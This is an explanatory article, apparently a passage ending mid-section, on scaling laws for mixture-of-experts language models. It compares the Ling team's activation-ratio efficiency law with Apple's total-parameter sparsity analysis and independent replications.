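# Activation ratio and the efficiency of mixture-of-experts models: scaling laws for total and active parameters

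## How a mixture-of-experts model works and how its size is counted

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model stores many parameters, the numbers it learns in training, but uses only some of them to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Computation per token depends mainly on the number of parameters used, so an MoE model can store ten or twenty times as many parameters as a dense model and still do about the same amount of computation per token. Research on how MoE models scale starts by asking how much better a model is than one that does the same computation per token but stores fewer parameters.

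### From the feed-forward layer to the experts

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each token separately. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, give the standard form of the feed-forward layer:

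FFN(x) = φ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the vector from d numbers to d_ff numbers, usually 4d. The nonlinear function φ then lets the layer compute more than a single matrix could, and W₂ reduces the result back to d numbers. When d_ff is 4d, the two matrices hold 8d² parameters, compared with about 4d² in a standard attention layer. Designers put the experts in the feed-forward layers because these layers account for most of the parameters and computation.

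An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many of them, the experts, each with its own weights. For every token the layer goes through four steps:

1. A small component called the router multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix, which yields one score per expert.
2. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights pᵢ that add up to one.
3. The router keeps the K experts with the highest weights. The other experts do no computation for this token.
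4. The layer adds up the outputs of the K chosen experts, each multiplied by its weight: y = Σ pᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x).

The multiplication in the last step also makes the router trainable. Picking the top K is an all-or-nothing choice, with no slope for training to follow. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* that because the weight pᵢ scales the expert's output, a small change in the weight slightly changes the model's error, and the router can learn from that. Although this works in practice, they note that it adjusts the weights of the chosen experts and does not directly optimize the choice itself.

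Mixtures of experts date from 1991, when the mixture was the whole model. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made it a layer inside a larger language model, between two LSTM layers (an older recurrent design), and built versions with up to 137 billion parameters. In one series, every model did about 8 million multiply-and-add operations per word and used four experts at a time, while the number of stored experts rose from 4 to 4,096. The largest model had 24% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, than baselines that did the same computation. By 2020 researchers had added the layer to the transformer. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, cut the number of experts used per token to one, although earlier work had assumed that a router needed at least two to compare. They treated parameter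 count as something to scale independently of computation per token. Their models had up to a trillion parameters and pre-trained up to seven times faster than a dense model with the same FLOPs (floating-point operations) per token.

A router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the favored experts train faster, so the router picks them even more, and the rest of the stored parameters are wasted. The usual remedy is an extra penalty during training. Fedus and colleagues used α × n × Σ fᵢPᵢ, where n is the number of experts, fᵢ the fraction of tokens that went to expert i, and Pᵢ the average weight the router gave that expert. The penalty is lowest when tokens are spread evenly. They set α to 0.01, which was enough to balance the load without overwhelming the main training objective. They also capped the number of tokens each expert could take in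 a batch. Tokens over the cap, typically fewer than 1% of all tokens, skipped the layer. Some newer models do without most of the penalty. For example, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, give each expert a bias that rises when the expert is underused. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not the weights on their outputs.

Many recent models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's choices. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued in *DeepSeekMoE* that without shared experts, several routed experts would each have to learn the same common knowledge, which wastes parameters. A shared expert can store that knowledge once, so the routed experts can specialize.

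### Total parameters, active parameters and the ratios between them

Total parameters (N) are all the parameters a model stores, and they determine how much memory it needs. Active parameters (Na) are the ones that a single token uses: the chosen experts, any shared experts, and everything outside the experts, such as attention. The active share is Na divided by N. The activation ratio (A) counts experts instead of parameters. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study by Ant Group's Ling team, defines it as the number of experts used per token divided by the total number in the layer, with shared experts included in both counts.

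The activation ratio can differ from the active share of parameters, as it does in Ling-mini-beta, a model that matched a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters. Each MoE layer has one shared expert and 384 routed experts, of which the router picks 12 for each token. The activation ratio is therefore 13/385, or 3.4%. The model has 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion, so its active share is 4.9%.

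Its published dimensions explain the gap. Each expert has three matrices of 2,048 by 384, or about 2.36 million parameters. Assuming that 19 of the 20 layers are MoE layers and one is dense, which reproduces the published total, the experts hold 17.26 billion parameters, and each token uses 0.58 billion of them. Attention adds roughly 0.21 billion, and every token uses all of it. Attention therefore accounts for about 1% of the model's stored parameters and a quarter of its active ones. The activation ratio ignores attention, so it understates the active share, and the understatement gets worse as designers add experts.

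Sparsity, the fraction left unused, has the same ambiguity. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) counts experts, so a model with K of its E experts active has sparsity 1 − K/E. The paper warns that this figure does not give the active parameter count, because the rest of the network is always active. Sarkar and colleagues count parameters, and define sparsity as 1 − Na/N. For Ling-mini-beta, the two definitions give 96.6% (with the shared expert counted) and 95.1%. At high sparsity, a difference of one or two percentage points is a large difference in design. Here, 96.6% means that the layer stores about 30 experts for each one it uses, while 95.1% means that the model stores about 21 parameters for each one it uses.

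Granularity (G) describes how finely a designer splits the feed-forward layer into experts. Krajewski and colleagues introduced it as d_ff/d_expert, where d_expert is the hidden width of one expert. Splitting every expert in two and activating twice as many leaves N and Na unchanged but gives the router far more combinations to choose from. In an example from Dai and colleagues, choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations. If each expert is split into four, choosing 8 of 64 allows more than 4.4 billion. Researchers disagree about whether finer splitting always improves a model.

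Tian and colleagues define granularity as 2d/d_expert instead. Since d_ff is usually 4d, this gives half the older value for the same expert. An optimal granularity of 12 therefore means experts of width d/6 under their definition and d/3 under the older one. The paper reports a granularity of 12 for Ling-mini-beta, but the model's dimensions, d = 2,048 and d_expert = 384, give 10.7 under their definition.

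| Quantity | Formula | Source of the definition | Ling-mini-beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation ratio | experts used / all experts, shared included | Tian and colleagues | 3.4% |
| Active share | Na/N | general use | 4.9% |
| Sparsity, in experts | 1 − K/E | Abnar and colleagues | 96.6% |
| Sparsity, in parameters | 1 − Na/N | Sarkar and colleagues | 95.1% |
| Granularity | 2d/d_expert | Tian and colleagues | 10.7 |
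| Granularity | d_ff/d_expert, with d_ff = 4d | Krajewski and colleagues | 21.3 |

Whether shared experts are counted can also change the ratio. Ling-mini-beta's ratio is 12/384, or 3.1%, if its shared expert is left out of both counts. Tian and colleagues quote this figure when they predict the efficiency of such a design.

Symbols, like terms, vary between papers. Clark and colleagues write N for the active size and P for the total. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses G for the number of active experts, which would be 13 here, and S for the proportion of those that are shared. Other papers use S for sparsity.

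Some stored parameters are in neither the experts nor attention. Krajewski and colleagues leave the embedding table (which turns tokens into vectors) and the router out of their active count. This omission is harmless for most models, but in LongCat Flash Lite an embedding table takes up about 31 billion of 68.5 billion parameters, according to *MoE Model Sparsity*, an online chart that plots released models by active share and activation ratio.

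### Computation, loss and the dense scaling law

Training on one token takes about six FLOPs for each parameter in use: a multiplication and an addition in the forward pass, which makes the prediction, and about twice that in the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. For a dense model trained on D tokens the total is C ≈ 6ND. For an MoE model only the active parameters count:

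C ≈ 6 × Na × D

Abnar and colleagues checked this shortcut, using a context of 2,048 tokens, against a fuller count that added up attention, experts and the output layer separately. The two counts were close at every level of sparsity, and closer for larger models. The shortcut leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which grows with context length, so it should be less accurate for models trained on very long texts.

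Training Ling-mini-beta on one trillion tokens took about 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs by this formula. A dense model with the same 17.5 billion total parameters would have needed about 1.05 × 10²³, roughly twenty times as much. However, both models need the same amount of memory to hold their weights, 35 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Researchers compare models by their loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the 24% drop in perplexity in 2017 corresponds to a loss about 0.27 lower.

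For dense models the standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a DeepMind study often called "Chinchilla" after the model it produced:

L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

The constant e is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The term a/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain even with perfect training. The term b/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps. Researchers find the constants by training many models and fitting the curve, and the values vary with the data and the method.

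Krajewski and colleagues fitted a = 16.3, α = 0.126, b = 26.7, β = 0.127 and e = 0.47 to their dense models. For one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.98, the sum of 1.20 for model size, 1.31 for data and the constant 0.47. Doubling the parameters reduces the model-size term by about 8% and brings the loss to 2.88. Doubling the tokens instead lowers the loss by about as much.

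With a fixed compute budget C, doubling N in a dense model halves the number of tokens D it can be trained on. Training is compute-optimal when the split between model size and tokens gives the lowest loss for the budget. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the loss formula and setting the derivative to zero gives α × a/N^α = β × b/D^β. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Fitted values of α and β tend to be close, in which case the best N and D both grow roughly as the square root of the budget and the best number of tokens per parameter stays nearly constant, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains.

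Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to establish this, then tested it on a larger model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher, a model four times its size that had used the same compute on 300 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*, a replication attempt, found that the published constants were inconsistent with the ratio of 20, but its own refitted constants agreed with it.

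The rule only minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Many developers instead train a smaller model for longer because it costs less to run. For MoE models, the ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on whether total or active parameters are counted. Ling-mini-beta was trained on about 57 tokens per total parameter and nearly 1,200 per active parameter.

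IsoFLOP curves, which plot final loss against model size at a fixed compute budget, show the optimal model size directly. Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and at each one they trained models of many sizes with just enough tokens to use up the budget. On every curve, loss fell to a minimum and then rose, because models below the optimal size were too small and those above it were trained on too little text. Abnar and colleagues extended the method to MoE models by adding sparsity as a second axis, which turns each curve into a surface.

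The extra axis is necessary because a dense model has only one parameter count, N, which appears in both the size term of the loss formula and the compute formula. A designer therefore cannot improve the size term without using more compute. In an MoE model, compute depends on the active parameter count, Na, so N can grow while compute stays the same. Scaling-law studies disagree about how much the size term depends on N and how much on Na.

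## The case that the activation ratio sets the efficiency advantage

Tian and colleagues argue that, for a given amount of computation per token, the compute an MoE model saves over a dense one depends mainly on the activation ratio, the share of experts each token uses. They say the saving also grows with the training budget, while expert size has a smaller effect and other design choices hardly matter. They combined these effects into one formula, used it to design Ling-mini-beta, and trained that model alongside a dense one to test the prediction. The study came out in July 2025 and appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The conference version renames the test model MoE-mini and keeps the main findings and figures.

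### Efficiency leverage

Tian and colleagues measure the saving as efficiency leverage (EL), the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the MoE model needs:

EL = C_dense / C_MoE, at equal loss

An EL of 5 means that a dense model would need five times as much compute to perform as well. The team preferred a ratio because raw loss depends on the training text, while a ratio between two models trained on the same text may also hold for other text. This is reasonable to expect, but they have not yet shown it, because they used one data mixture for nearly all their experiments.

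To calculate an EL, Tian and colleagues train each architecture at several compute budgets and fit a curve to the losses. In the conference version, the curve is L(C) = αC^β + b, where β is negative and b is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. They then take the MoE model's loss at its own budget and solve the dense model's curve for the budget that gives the same loss.

Loss falls slowly with compute, so a small difference in loss means a large difference in EL. With the constants that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to dense models, the reducible part of the loss (everything above the constant term) falls as C^−0.063 when size and data are in the best proportion. An MoE model that lowers this part by 10% has an EL of 5.3, and one that lowers it by 11% has an EL of 6.3. An error of one percentage point in the reducible loss therefore changes EL by almost a fifth, and the difference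 between an EL of 6 and an EL of 7 is close to the smallest that such curves can measure.

### How the experiments isolated the activation ratio

A poorly tuned model wastes compute whatever its architecture, so the team first worked out how to train dense and MoE models well. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the Ling Team's technical report on the larger models that followed, says the team used nearly a thousand runs to derive a rule for the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many tokens the model processes between updates). At large compute budgets, MoE models trained best with bigger batches and lower learning rates than dense models. The report attributes this to routing. Each expert learns from only part of a batch, so it needs a bigger batch to get a reliable update.

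Tian and colleagues also compared ways of dividing a compute budget between model size and training tokens. The best MoE model did less computation per token than the best dense model and trained on more tokens. Giving both kinds of model the same number of tokens would therefore leave the MoE models undertrained. This is how Tian and colleagues explain the shrinking advantage that Clark and colleagues had reported. In their main experiments, Tian and colleagues trained each model on more than three times its optimal number of tokens, to resemble the long runs that developers favor.

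The central experiment varied only the number of routed experts, doubling it repeatedly from 2 to 256. Each token always went through two routed experts and one shared expert, so computation per token stayed the same. Counting only routed experts, the activation ratio fell from 100% (2 of 2) to 0.8% (2 of 256). With the shared expert included, the lowest ratio would be 1.2% (3 of 257).

The team ran the sweep at six model sizes, from 8 layers with vectors of 384 numbers to 22 layers with vectors of 1,280, and compared losses at budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The full study included more than 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters. The published dimensions of the largest model in the sweep imply about 0.4 billion active parameters, so it used as much computation per token as a small language model.

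At every compute budget, loss fell as the number of experts grew, and it was lowest at the lowest activation ratio tested, 0.8%. Efficiency leverage (EL) rose as the activation ratio fell, and at any given ratio it also rose with the budget. Separate sweeps over expert size, shared experts, the position of dense layers and the balance between attention and experts showed smaller effects, so the team calls the activation ratio the primary driver of efficiency.

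The budget may matter because it affects how much text each expert sees. When each token uses 2 of 256 experts, the average routed expert trains on 0.8% of the tokens. On a short run, that may be too few to make the expert useful, but a larger budget provides more. The training curves fit this explanation, since MoE models started more slowly than dense ones and caught up later, but the sweep does not rule out other explanations.

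The choice of learning rate and batch size is a weak point in the design. The team fitted its rule for setting them on MoE models with 4 of 64 routed experts active, and checked it at activation ratios between 4.7% and 10.9%. At each model size, the main sweep used the same learning rate and batch size for all eight pool sizes. If very sparse models need different settings, the comparison was not quite even.

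They do need different settings. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, trained 1,800 models at activation ratios of 100%, 25%, 6.25% and 3.1% and fitted these formulas for the best learning rate η and batch size B, with C in FLOPs and B and D in tokens:

η = 0.834 × C^−0.139 × A^0.136

B = 6.48 × D^0.518 × A^−0.084

Going from 4 of 64 experts to 2 of 256 divides the activation ratio by eight. By these formulas, that lowers the best learning rate by about a quarter and raises the best batch size by about a fifth. The sparsest models in the 2025 sweep probably trained with too high a learning rate, and better settings would have made low activation ratios look slightly stronger.

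The effect on loss is small. The 2026 study compared its formulas with two older rules that ignore the activation ratio, refitted to the same data, on a model with 12 billion total parameters and 1/64 of its experts active. Settings from the older rules gave a training loss 0.10% and 0.14% higher. Using the dense constants above, a 0.1% difference in loss corresponds to roughly 2% of compute, far too little to reverse the ordering in the 2025 sweep. The newer runs used a different optimizer and a different form of attention, so the correction may not carry over exactly.

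The 2026 study also gives some independent reason to treat the activation ratio as a separate variable. The best learning rate changed with the ratio both among models with the same number of active parameters and among models with the same total number of parameters. Using 4 of 64 experts instead of 2 moved the best settings in the direction the formulas predict. Splitting each expert in two, which keeps the ratio the same, left them nearly unchanged. These results are about how to train MoE models, not how much compute they save. The study lists efficiency laws for very sparse models as an open question.

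### The joint law

Tian and colleagues combine the three influences on EL in one formula:

EL = Â^(a + d log C + γ(log G)² + β log G)

C is the training budget, G is granularity in the team's definition (2d/d_expert), and Â is an adjusted activation ratio. The fitted constants are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, γ = 0.0167 and β = −0.117. The adjustment follows a form that Clark and colleagues had used for the number of experts, and it has two constants of its own. One came out so large, at about 5 × 10¹⁶, that it has no effect, which leaves

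Â = A + 0.0163

For a sparse model, Â is less than one, and the exponent is negative at these budgets, so a lower activation ratio gives a higher EL. The size of the exponent determines how fast EL rises as the ratio falls.

The budget C affects the exponent through a + d log C. Multiplying the budget by ten makes the exponent more negative by 0.0761, which raises EL by 16% for a model with an activation ratio of 12.5%, by 26% at 3.1% and by 33% at 0.8%. Sparser designs therefore gain more from a larger budget, and no single multiplier can describe a design's efficiency advantage at all scales.

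Granularity enters through the term γ(log G)² + β log G, which has a shallow minimum. EL is highest at that minimum and falls for larger or smaller experts. At an activation ratio of 3.1% and a budget of 10²² FLOPs, raising G from 2 to 12 increases EL from 5.3 to 7.2. The term does not contain C, so the best expert size is the same at every budget.

The added 0.0163 makes EL level off as the activation ratio falls. It has little effect at a ratio of 25%, but at 0.8% it is twice as large as the ratio itself, so cutting the ratio further raises EL only a little. When every expert is active, the formula gives an EL of 0.99, close to the 1 expected for a dense model.

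The paper does not state the bases of its logarithms, but its results strongly indicate base 2 for G and base 10 for C. With base 2, the valley's lowest point is at G = 11.3, close to the optimum of about 12 that the team observed. With natural logarithms, it would be at 33, well outside the tested range of 2 to 16. For C, base 10 gives values that match the published ones, whereas natural logarithms would put EL above 5,000.

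Take a budget of 10²² FLOPs and G = 12, the case for which the team published a prediction. Log C is 22 and log G is 3.585, so the exponent is

1.2300 − 1.6742 + 0.2146 − 0.4194 = −0.6490

At an activation ratio of 3.1%, Â is about 0.0475 and EL is 0.0475^−0.649, or 7.2. This agrees with the paper's prediction of an EL above 7 for this design. The table gives the same calculation for other ratios and for a smaller budget.

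| Activation ratio | Experts stored per expert used | EL at 10²⁰ FLOPs | EL at 10²² FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 12.5% | 8 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 6.25% | 16 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 3.1% | 32 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 1.6% | 64 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| 0.8% | 128 | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| approaching 0 | no limit | 7.7 | 14.5 |

Each row except the last doubles the number of experts a model must store. At 10²² FLOPs, lowering the activation ratio from 12.5% to 3.1% quadruples the number of experts and doubles EL. Lowering it from 3.1% to 0.8% quadruples the number again but raises EL by only 55%. Any further increase in experts could raise EL by at most another 29%. A design at 3.1% therefore already has half of the highest EL the formula allows.

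Under the law, a lower activation ratio is always better, but the gains shrink as the ratio falls, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. The ceiling of 14.5 is much less certain than the values in the middle of the table, because it depends on a slight bend at the two or three lowest ratios tested. The formula also cannot represent a ratio that is too low, because Â always falls when A falls, so the fit would miss any turning point below 0.8%.

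Other entries in the table also go beyond the experiments. The sweep over activation ratios used large experts, mostly with G = 2, while the sweep over expert sizes kept the activation ratio at 3.1%. The EL of 11.2 for small experts at 0.8% comes from multiplying the two effects, which assumes they do not interact. Tian and colleagues made this assumption to keep the number of runs manageable, and they name it as a limitation. Routing among thousands of small experts may well be harder than routing among 256 large ones, in which case the true EL would be lower.

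To check the formula, Tian and colleagues fitted it only to cases with an EL below 6 and then compared it with the higher ones. They report an R² of 0.986, which means that the formula accounts for nearly all the variation in EL, and the held-out cases also lay close to it. However, according to the formula, none of the listed designs reaches an EL of 6 within the largest training budget listed for them, 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The held-out values thus appear to come from loss curves extended to larger budgets, not from models trained at those budgets. If so, the check shows that the formula agrees with the extended curves, but not that real models follow them. The team trained two larger models to test that.

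### The test against a dense model

The team compared Ling-mini-beta with a dense model of 6.11 billion parameters, about 7.1 times Ling-mini-beta's active count. It trained both on the same trillion tokens with the same type of attention, and set each model's learning rate and batch size by that model's own rule. If the prediction of an EL above 7 was right, the two should perform about equally well after training.

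The dense model learned faster at first, but Ling-mini-beta gradually caught up, and over the last 100 billion tokens their losses differed by about 0.01. Using the constants that Krajewski and colleagues fitted for dense models, a loss difference of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 8% in the size of a 6-billion-parameter model, so the gap hardly affects the comparison.

The paper is inconsistent about which model had the lower loss. Its results section describes Ling-mini-beta as nearly matching the dense model, which implies that the dense model's loss was slightly lower, but its discussion cites the same training curves as evidence that MoE models eventually outperform dense ones.

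The MoE model averaged 45.5 across 34 benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model, and scored higher on 25 of them.

| Category | Dense model, 6.1B | Ling-mini-beta |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| Professional knowledge | 44.0 | 44.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Code | 36.9 | 39.8 |
| Mathematics | 32.9 | 34.7 |

Ling-mini-beta's lead in code comes largely from one test, HumanEval-Plus, where it scored 51.8 and the dense model scored 35.4. This result is odd because HumanEval-Plus applies stricter checks to the problems in HumanEval, yet both models scored higher on it. The two tests were probably run under different conditions. Ling-mini-beta also fell 12 points behind on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its average is about 1.5 points higher than the dense model's with or without these two outliers, which suggests rough parity or a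 small lead.

Whether parity amounts to an EL of 7 depends on how one counts compute. The ratio of 7.1 compares active parameters. The paper's appendix counts FLOPs more fully. It adds up the FLOPs for attention, the feed-forward layers and the output layer (which turns the final vector into a prediction), then triples the sum to include the backward pass. Unlike the shortcut 6 × Na × D, this count includes the compute used to compare tokens with one another.

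With the published dimensions and a context of 8,192 tokens, the fuller count gives 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs for Ling-mini-beta, nearly twice the 5.1 × 10²¹ from the shortcut. This would explain why the team compared the model with their prediction for 10²² FLOPs. The same count gives 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs for the dense model, so the ratio between the two is 4.9 rather than 7.1.

The ratio falls because sparsity saves computation only in the feed-forward layers, where the dense model uses 8.2 times as much as Ling-mini-beta. Attention and the output layer make up nearly two-thirds of Ling-mini-beta's computation, and the dense model uses only about three times as much for these parts. The overall ratio becomes 5.4 with a context of 4,096 tokens, and 6.2 if the output layer is also left out. The appendix formula, as printed, also omits one attention matrix and one of the shared expert's three matrices,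 but restoring them barely changes the result.

In FLOPs, which is how the team defines EL, the pair supports a value of roughly 5 to 6. This is still a large saving, but it is below the 7.2 that the law predicts for the same design and budget. The shortfall is modest given how sensitive EL is to small differences in loss. However, the measured 7 matches the predicted 7 only because it compares parameters, while the prediction compares FLOPs.

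Comparing two models trained on the same number of tokens also does not match the definition of EL exactly, because a dense model with a better balance of size and data might have reached the same loss with less compute. The difference is probably small. Using the constants from Krajewski and colleagues, a dense model with the best balance would have needed about 5% less compute than the one the team trained.

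The more serious limit is that the comparison covers only one pair of models. It confirms that a design with about 3% of its experts active can match a dense model several times its active size, at a budget well above those used for the fit. But it includes no models with activation ratios of 12.5% or 0.8%, so it does not test the law's main claim about how EL changes with the activation ratio.

The Ling team then applied the law to larger models. *Every Activation Boosted* describes a family with up to a trillion parameters in which every model activates 8 of 256 routed experts and one shared expert. It presents an EL of about 7 as confirmed in practice because the smallest model, with 1.4 billion active parameters, matches dense models of up to 10 billion, and the middle one, with 6.1 billion active, matches dense models of up to 40 billion. These ratios, 7.1 and 6.6, fit the prediction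 well. However, the comparisons do not control for training data and methods, and the team put considerable effort into both. Some of the gain could come from better data, so these results add less support than the smaller controlled pair.

### Replications and conflicting results

The best independent evidence comes from *Slicing and Dicing*, by Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington and New York University. They trained over 2,000 models with 10 million to 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion total parameters. They held the active feed-forward parameters constant and varied the number and size of the experts separately. At most, the experts in a layer stored 128 times as many parameters as one token used, which is an activation ratio of 0.8%, the lowest the Ling team had tested.

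Loss improved all the way to that limit at every model size, whether the extra parameters came from more experts or from larger ones. The researchers repeated some runs with five random seeds and found almost no variation in loss, so the trend is unlikely to be due to chance. Two teams using different data and code have therefore found a trend in the same direction over the same range.

Li and colleagues also tested whether splitting the feed-forward layer helps by itself. They divided a dense layer into two, four or eight smaller networks and kept all of them active, so the total and active parameter counts stayed the same. Loss got worse at every size they tried. The benefit of an MoE layer evidently comes from the parameters it stores but doesn't use for a given token, rather than from the split itself, as the case for the activation ratio requires.

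Their results also suggest that MoE models need a minimum amount of training before they have any advantage, which the joint law does not capture. No MoE design beat the dense baseline at 10 million or 20 million active parameters, but from 50 million upward even badly chosen designs often did. When the researchers trained the 10-million-parameter models on 20 times as much data, and the 20-million-parameter models on five times as much, the results resembled those at 50 million.

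That finding agrees with the Ling team's claim that EL grows with the budget. However, the formula predicts that an MoE model with G = 12 breaks even at about 3 × 10¹³ FLOPs. A model with 10 million active parameters uses that much compute to train on half a million tokens, far fewer than in any normal training run. The Ling team's smallest budget was 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and the law evidently fails somewhere below it. Li and colleagues did not estimate EL, so their study supports the claim that it grows with the budget but does not test the law's exponents.

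Zhao and colleagues fitted a law with more variables to 446 runs, on models with up to 9 billion total parameters and 100 billion training tokens. Unlike the Ling team's law, theirs implies that models can be too sparse as well as too dense. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of formula, since only theirs allows an optimum between the two extremes. But that choice cannot explain the raw losses in the other two studies, which kept falling as the activation ratio dropped to 0.8% at fixed computation per token. Within that range and under that condition, the evidence favors the Ling team's conclusion, but the question is open at lower ratios.

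Estimates that agree on the direction can still differ in size. Krajewski and colleagues reported savings of more than ten times, while most of the values Tian and colleagues measured were below ten. Tian and colleagues point out that the earlier models activated 1 in 64 experts and their own baseline 1 in 32. Under the joint law, that difference alone raises EL by a factor of 1.3 at 10²² FLOPs. Tian and colleagues also tuned the settings for each budget, whereas the earlier study used the same settings throughout. An EL value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the activation ratio, budget and tuning method behind it.

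The case is limited because EL counts only theoretical FLOPs. It leaves out memory, communication between chips and the time a run takes, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. Ling-mini-beta, for example, stores 2.9 times as many parameters as the dense model it matches. Li, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, object that comparisons at fixed compute let total parameters grow to nearly 100 times the dense baseline's. A developer with limited memory could not use most of the configurations further down the table above.

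The experiments also leave open whether the activation ratio is the right way to describe the results. Computation per token stayed fixed while the pool grew, so every fall in the activation ratio was also a rise in total parameters. *Slicing and Dicing* describes the same pattern as a benefit of storing more parameters. Distinguishing the two descriptions requires varying the active count too. If efficiency depends on the ratio, a small model and a large one with 3% of their experts active should have the same EL at the same budget. If it depends on the total, a designer with a fixed budget should also consider whether to make the active part smaller and use the saved compute for more tokens or a larger pool.

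## The case that total parameters matter most, within a fixed compute budget

If a designer keeps one billion active parameters and lowers the active share from 10% to 5%, the total has to rise from 10 billion to 20 billion. Lowering the share and raising the total are the same change here, so researchers can learn which one better explains the results only by also varying the active parameters.

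Before the Ling team published its sweep, Abnar and colleagues at Apple had run similar experiments and concluded that, within a fixed training budget, adding stored parameters lowers loss more than adding computation per token does. They released the study in January 2025 and presented it later that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

### Loss as a surface over size and sparsity

Abnar and colleagues trained MoE models at five compute budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs, and at seven levels of sparsity, with 0 to 98% of experts unused. They raised sparsity by storing more experts, using fewer of them, or both, so both total and active parameter counts varied. Since each budget was fixed, a model with fewer active parameters could train on more tokens.

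For each budget, they fitted a surface that predicts loss from total parameters N and sparsity S. The surface is quadratic in log N and −log(1 − S), with extra terms for the product of the two. Here −log(1 − S) is the logarithm of the number of experts stored per expert used. The product terms let the best model size depend on sparsity, and vice versa.

At any fixed sparsity, the curve of loss against model size had the same U-shape that Hoffmann and colleagues had found for dense models. As sparsity rose, the lowest point of the curve moved to a larger total size, a smaller active size and a lower loss. The best sparse model therefore has more parameters than the best dense one, does less computation per token and trains on more text. Loss fell with sparsity at about the same rate at every budget tested, so the benefit did not shrink as budgets grew. Fitting a separate curve for each sparsity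 level, without the surface, showed the same trends.

The result changes when total size is fixed, as it is for a developer with limited memory. Each increase in sparsity then removes active parameters. Loss fell and then rose as sparsity increased, so the best sparsity was inside the tested range. This optimum moved toward 100% for larger models. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, a dense model (zero sparsity) was best at most budgets.

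The optimal sparsity fell as the training budget grew, so larger budgets favored denser models. The paper's discussion section states the opposite, but its plot and appendix both show this trend.

Both trends make sense if sparsity helps by letting a model train on more tokens with the same compute. A large model with a small compute budget trains on too little text, so reducing the compute per token helps it a lot. If the budget grows while total parameters stay fixed, the model can train on plenty of text, and the extra compute is better used to activate more parameters for each token.

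All of these results are about pretraining loss. On reading comprehension, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss.

### Why sparsity can hurt at fixed data and help at fixed compute

Abnar and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all budgets. It adds two terms to the dense scaling law:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

The fitted exponents are α = 0.596, β = 0.395, λ = −0.167, δ = 0.160 and γ = 0.160. The other constants are a = 16,612.5, b = 5,455.67, c = 0.46, d = 17.26 and e = 0.94.

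Because λ is negative, the third term equals 0.46 × (1 − S)^0.167, which shrinks as sparsity rises, while the fourth term grows. The fourth term's two exponents are almost equal, so it is close to 17.26/((1 − S)N)^0.16. Since (1 − S)N is a rough estimate of the active parameters, the fourth term is a penalty for having few of them.

With N and D fixed, only these two terms change with sparsity. For models with fewer than about 6 billion total parameters, the penalty grows faster than the third term shrinks, so any sparsity raises the loss. This is expected, because the sparser model has the same number of total parameters and trains on the same text but does less computation.

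With compute fixed, the data term also changes, because the number of tokens is D = C/(6Na). Halving the active parameters doubles the tokens and cuts b/D^β by 24%. The table applies the formula to a model with 2 billion total parameters, treating 1 − S as the active share. The third column is for training on 8.3 billion tokens, and the fourth is for training on as many tokens as 10²⁰ FLOPs allows.

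| Experts in use | Tokens that 10²⁰ FLOPs pay for | Loss with 8.3 billion tokens | Loss with 10²⁰ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.3 billion | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 50% | 17 billion | 2.68 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 33 billion | 2.71 | 2.44 |
| 10% | 83 billion | 2.77 | 2.38 |
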